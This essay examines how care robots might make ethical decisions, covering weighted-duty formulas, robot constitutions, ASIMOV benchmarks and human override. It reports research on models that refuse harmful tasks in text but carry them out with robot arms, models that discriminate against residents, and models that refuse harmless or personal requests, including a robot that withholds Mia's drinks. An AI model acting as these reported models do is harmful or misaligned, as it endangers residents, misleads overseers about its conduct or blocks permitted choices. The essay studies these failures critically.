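In the late 2000s, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built EthEl, a program that decides when to remind a patient to take medicine and when to notify an overseer, such as a doctor. The overseer enters the greatest harm that could come from missing the medicine, the greatest good that could come from taking it, and how many hours would pass before the harm occurred or the benefit was lost. As time passes, the program gives staying silent a lower score. Eventually it reminds the patient and, if she ignores the reminder, notifies the overseer. The Andersons used software that learned the program's priorities from cases on which ethicists agreed.

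Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, use a formula that is easier to follow by hand. Their program multiplies an action's expected effect on each moral goal by the weight of that goal, then adds up the results:

score of an action = Σ (effect on a goal × weight of the goal)

The goals come from medical ethics and are, in order of importance, autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Suppose a robot applies the formula to the refused anticoagulant and rates each effect from −2, a serious breach of the duty, to +2. "Her choices" covers both whether she takes the tablet and who hears about it. Avoiding harm has a weight of 2 and doing good a weight of 1. Justice is left out because it is the same for every option. All the numbers are invented.

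| Option | Her choices | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Total if her choices weigh 3 | Total if her choices weigh 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the matter | +2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Offer the tablet once more later | +1 | 0 | +1 | **4** | 2 |
| Tell the nurse | −2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | **3** |

The robot offers the tablet again if the woman's choices have a weight of 3, but tells the nurse if they have a weight of 1, although nothing about her or her medicine has changed. At a weight of w, offering the tablet again scores w + 1 and telling the nurse scores 5 − 2w, so the decision changes at w = 4/3. Above w = 4, the robot drops the matter.

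With a weight of 3, the robot would also never prefer telling the nurse, even if a stroke were almost certain. However great the danger, dropping the matter would score at least 6 − 4 − 2 = 0, and telling the nurse would score at most −6 + 4 + 2 = 0. Because the scale stops at −2, these weights act as a fixed ranking, which the designer wanted to avoid.

Pontier and colleagues also try to measure a person's ability to decide. They rate information, cognitive functioning and reflection from 0 to 1 and multiply the three. If the man with Lewy body dementia scores 0.9 on each in the morning, the result is 0.73. If his cognitive functioning falls to 0.3 in the evening, the result drops to 0.24. The score follows his condition through the day, but multiplying exaggerates small shortfalls. Someone who scores 0.7 on each gets only 0.34, not far above the man's evening score. The robot would also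 have to estimate all three from the same unreliable signs as before.

Their program can reproduce the verdicts of medical ethicists and health judges in real cases. That shows the formula can match expert opinion on cases the experts have already decided, but not that it would be right about a new one. Pontier and colleagues also report a rule from the Andersons that a human carer should challenge a patient's decision only if the patient is not fully able to decide and the decision would cause harm or give up a large benefit. Under that rule, nobody should challenge the woman who understands her anticoagulant.

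### Reasoning about a request

A robot can also examine a request before deciding whether to obey it. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, proposed this in a competition at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation. The idea comes from guide dogs, which learn to disobey an unsafe command. Their robot would follow five steps:

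1. Keep to lasting objectives, such as residents' safety.
2. Work out what the person wants now.
3. Work out how the person expects to get it.
4. Check that plan against the lasting objectives.
5. If they conflict, suggest another way, explain the problem or refuse.

The entry treats requests for other people's belongings as a privacy problem. If a resident asked for a neighbour's medical report, the robot would recognise the breach of confidentiality and refuse. Ideally it would also explain why, but Paster and colleagues note that an explanation can reveal private information too. For example, a robot that says it can't fetch a neighbour's pills because they are for depression reveals the neighbour's condition.

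In their detailed example, a resident named Mohammed has breathing problems and depression, and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum that is closer. When he insists on the bag, the robot concludes that he wants cigarettes, refuses, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

Paster and colleagues criticise their own proposal, noting that the bag might contain a phone and that Mohammed might prefer smoking to better health if the choice were his. The five steps also don't specify when a robot should disobey, or what it should do when several users want different things. The team outlined ways to test the idea, including a video game in which one player acts as the resident and another as the robot, but the entry describes no working system.

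Refusing to fetch the bag goes too far, because the robot is keeping a man from his own property based on a guess. It could bring the bag and remind him that he can't smoke indoors. If the bag belongs to a neighbour, the robot has a much better reason to refuse, and it could offer to ask the neighbour. The five steps help a robot notice both conflicts, but they don't include priorities for resolving them.

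### Written rules for a language model

Roboticists said in 2009 that they could not program Asimov's laws because the laws are in English. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have removed that obstacle because they can directly apply rules written in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of such rules a constitution. The researchers put it at the start of a model's instructions and ask the model whether a proposed action would break any rule.

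The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, generated most of their rules automatically. Software added dangers to photographs of ordinary rooms, such as a chainsaw on a table, then wrote instructions that would be harmful to follow there and rules against them. Another process looked for situations where a rule gave a bad result, then amended the rule. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. Under the amended law, the robot should minimise harm.

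The researchers tested the constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, whose questions are drawn from edited images, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. A model's score is how often it agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. In a second test, they told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal model | Agreement, reversed values |
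|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Good Person", two rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last constitution had the best average, 84.3%. Long, specific rules helped mainly when the model's own values were bad. With a normal model, two rules did slightly better than 128. The comparison with no constitution is a little unfair, because without one the model had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable.

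Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a constitution before using it, and write that "humans have the final say". A care home manager could review two rules, but could hardly review a text as long as a short novel. They also acknowledge that their rules may conflict, and leave this for future work. One of their constitutions requires the robot to respect others' privacy, to obtain consent before acting, and to seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe. In the tablet case, these rules would recreate the original conflict. The same constitution also requires the robot always to prioritise human safety and well-being. This might resolve the conflict in favour of telling the nurse, but it might also stop the robot from respecting any risky choice.

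Rules written in plain English are also open to interpretation. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. It also flagged cutting an egg, which it classified as a living thing. The researchers consider the banana case a failure of common sense and the egg case a moral question on which people disagree.

Later tests have examined whether models can apply safety rules to what they see. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, ASIMOV-2.0. Three leading models averaged 92.3% accuracy at identifying the most likely injury in written scenes. In another task, models received a picture and a limit on the robot, such as the heaviest load it could lift, and had to point to objects the robot could handle safely. Depending on the model, 38.6%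 to 75% of the answers broke the limit. Models did better when they had more time to reason.

Google DeepMind's newer model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026). It stopped a humanoid when someone came close and restarted it once the area was clear. Another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when uncertain, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026).

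Even so, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare. The company also cautions in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". So a manufacturer of care robots can't treat the benchmark results as permission to use the model on a ward.

### Models that refuse in words and obey in action

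A model that recognises a harmful request in a conversation may still carry it out with a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. The models refused 73% of the time when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot, depending on the method of control. On a real two-armed robot, six models that directed the position of its grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials.

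Some models failed to recognise an object, for instance describing a baby doll as a white bag. Others recognised the objects but did not account for the consequences. One model read the ammonia and bleach labels in 21 trials and still tried to mix the contents in 18 of them. Models obeyed the order about the can in 174 runs on the real robot and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models cite these dangers in text. In a few trials, a model identified the doll and still stabbed it.

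The study used only five tasks with one wording each, and stabbing a doll does no real harm. But its main comparison kept the models and tasks the same and changed only how the models could act, so it does not depend on how serious each task was. The comparison is good evidence that a manufacturer can learn little about a robot from a safety test done in conversation.

The orders most relevant to a care home come from *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), which tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot. One instruction told the robot to refuse a patient water because they spoke a foreign language, and to serve another patient first. On average, the models' responses violated medical ethics 54.4% of the time. The median rate was 23.7% for companies' proprietary models and 72.8% for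 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Newer models did better. Models refused plausible orders, such as ignoring an alarm, less often than openly destructive ones.

A written reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average violation rate of the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. It also made one of them refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. Nakao and Takemoto tested planned actions rather than a physical robot, and they used another language model to judge the answers. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large differences between models.

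Discrimination can also occur when nobody orders it. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) reports that models described "gypsy" and "mute" people as untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. Models also accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids. A care home could write a good rule against discrimination and still get a robot that treats some residents as less trustworthy than others.

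Extra safeguards can help a capable model. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer that reduced the harm rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulation from 11.23% to zero. With this layer, four models did no observed harm in 13 runs each on a physical robot, although 13 runs without harm are consistent with a true harm rate as high as one in five. Another model, Grok 4.7, still caused harm in 38.46% of its physical runs, because it often failed to follow instructions and its movements were unstable.

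### Who chose the weights

In the scored example, whoever set the weight given to the woman's choices effectively decided whether her nurse would hear about the tablet. If the robot learns the weights from cases, the people who chose and judged those cases have this power. With a language model, the company that trained the model shares it with whoever wrote the constitution.

Defenders can answer that every robot reflects somebody's priorities, even one with a fixed ranking, and that people can at least inspect a written weight. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a simpler robot would be neutral, but seeing a weight is of little use to the woman unless she can also change it.

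The philosopher Jason Millar would give her that power. In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), he discusses hard personal choices, in which each option is better in some respects and none is better overall. A robot that settles such a choice without consulting the user acts much like doctors before the mid-twentieth century, who often made even end-of-life decisions for their patients. Millar argues that designers should return these choices to the user.

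Millar's main example is Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic with a broken pelvis and arm, who rents a care robot so that she can leave hospital early. Within a week, the robot decides that she has drunk enough and refuses to bring her more. Millar's worksheet asks designers to list her interests and their own, including their fear of being sued, and to consider how a human carer would behave. They then choose one of four levels of control:

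- The designers, experts or policymakers decide, and tell the user little.
- They decide, but explain the robot's behaviour in detail.
- The user decides in consultation with experts.
- The user decides alone.

Because Mia is in her own home, Millar accepts only the last two. The designers could still add a task that stands in for walking to the kitchen. If Mia were too drunk to complete it, the robot could refuse to bring another drink, since in that state she could not normally have fetched one herself.

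The proposal works well for the woman with the anticoagulant, who can decide how much her secrecy matters. It works less well when addiction or dementia casts doubt on the user's ability to choose, or when the choice affects someone else, as when a resident asks for a neighbour's bag. The worksheet was only a sketch, and Millar said design teams still had to validate it.

### Prediction and responsibility

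A robot that weighs each case is less predictable than one that follows a fixed ranking. If it scores duties, it could become somewhat more predictable by showing the woman examples at set-up, such as what it would do after one missed dose and after five. She could then change the weights if she disliked what it would do.

This is harder with a language model, because its written answers are poor evidence of how it will act. In Sun and colleagues' text test, the model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote, "I will not stab the baby doll". When it controlled the simulated robot and had the same list of objects, it attempted the stabbing every time. A manufacturer would have to test the robot's actions before promising the woman anything about them.

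Letting a robot choose can also make it easier for people to avoid blame. A care home might say that the robot made the decision, the robot's manufacturer might blame the language model, and the model's developer might point out that the terms of use forbid using it in healthcare. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Widder and Nafus, who found that developers at each stage of the AI supply chain tend to consider fairness important but see it as somebody else's problem.

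People who hold the tool view answer that someone chose to let the robot decide and remains responsible for that choice. This settles who should answer for the harm, but it doesn't ensure that anyone could have prevented it. A head of clinical safety who approves a constitution of 298,000 characters is responsible for rules that nobody has fully read. Manufacturers should therefore let a robot choose only among actions they would be prepared to defend in that situation. For example, it could weigh when to offer the tablet again, but not whether to break the woman's confidence.

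### People who can step in

Current guidelines also require that people be able to intervene while the robot is working, by stopping it or, under China's research guidelines, by confirming certain actions of a robot that keeps learning. This requirement applies however the robot makes its decisions, but it matters more when nobody can list those decisions in advance.

A robot that asks for help when it is uncertain meets only part of this demand. The models that put compressed air on a burner never mentioned the danger, so they probably wouldn't have asked about it. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals in Sun and colleagues' trials on the real robot came mid-task, which suggests that models check for harm at the start and rarely again. Confirmation points fixed in advance are safer because they don't depend on the robot noticing a problem. A designer could require one whenever the robot is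 about to heat something, hand over medicine or send health data to a new recipient.

Somebody still has to be available and pay attention, which is less likely if the robot asks forty times a day. The designer also has to choose the right person for the robot to ask. If the robot asked the nurse to confirm a report about the refused tablet, the request would reveal the secret, so in that case the robot should ask the woman.
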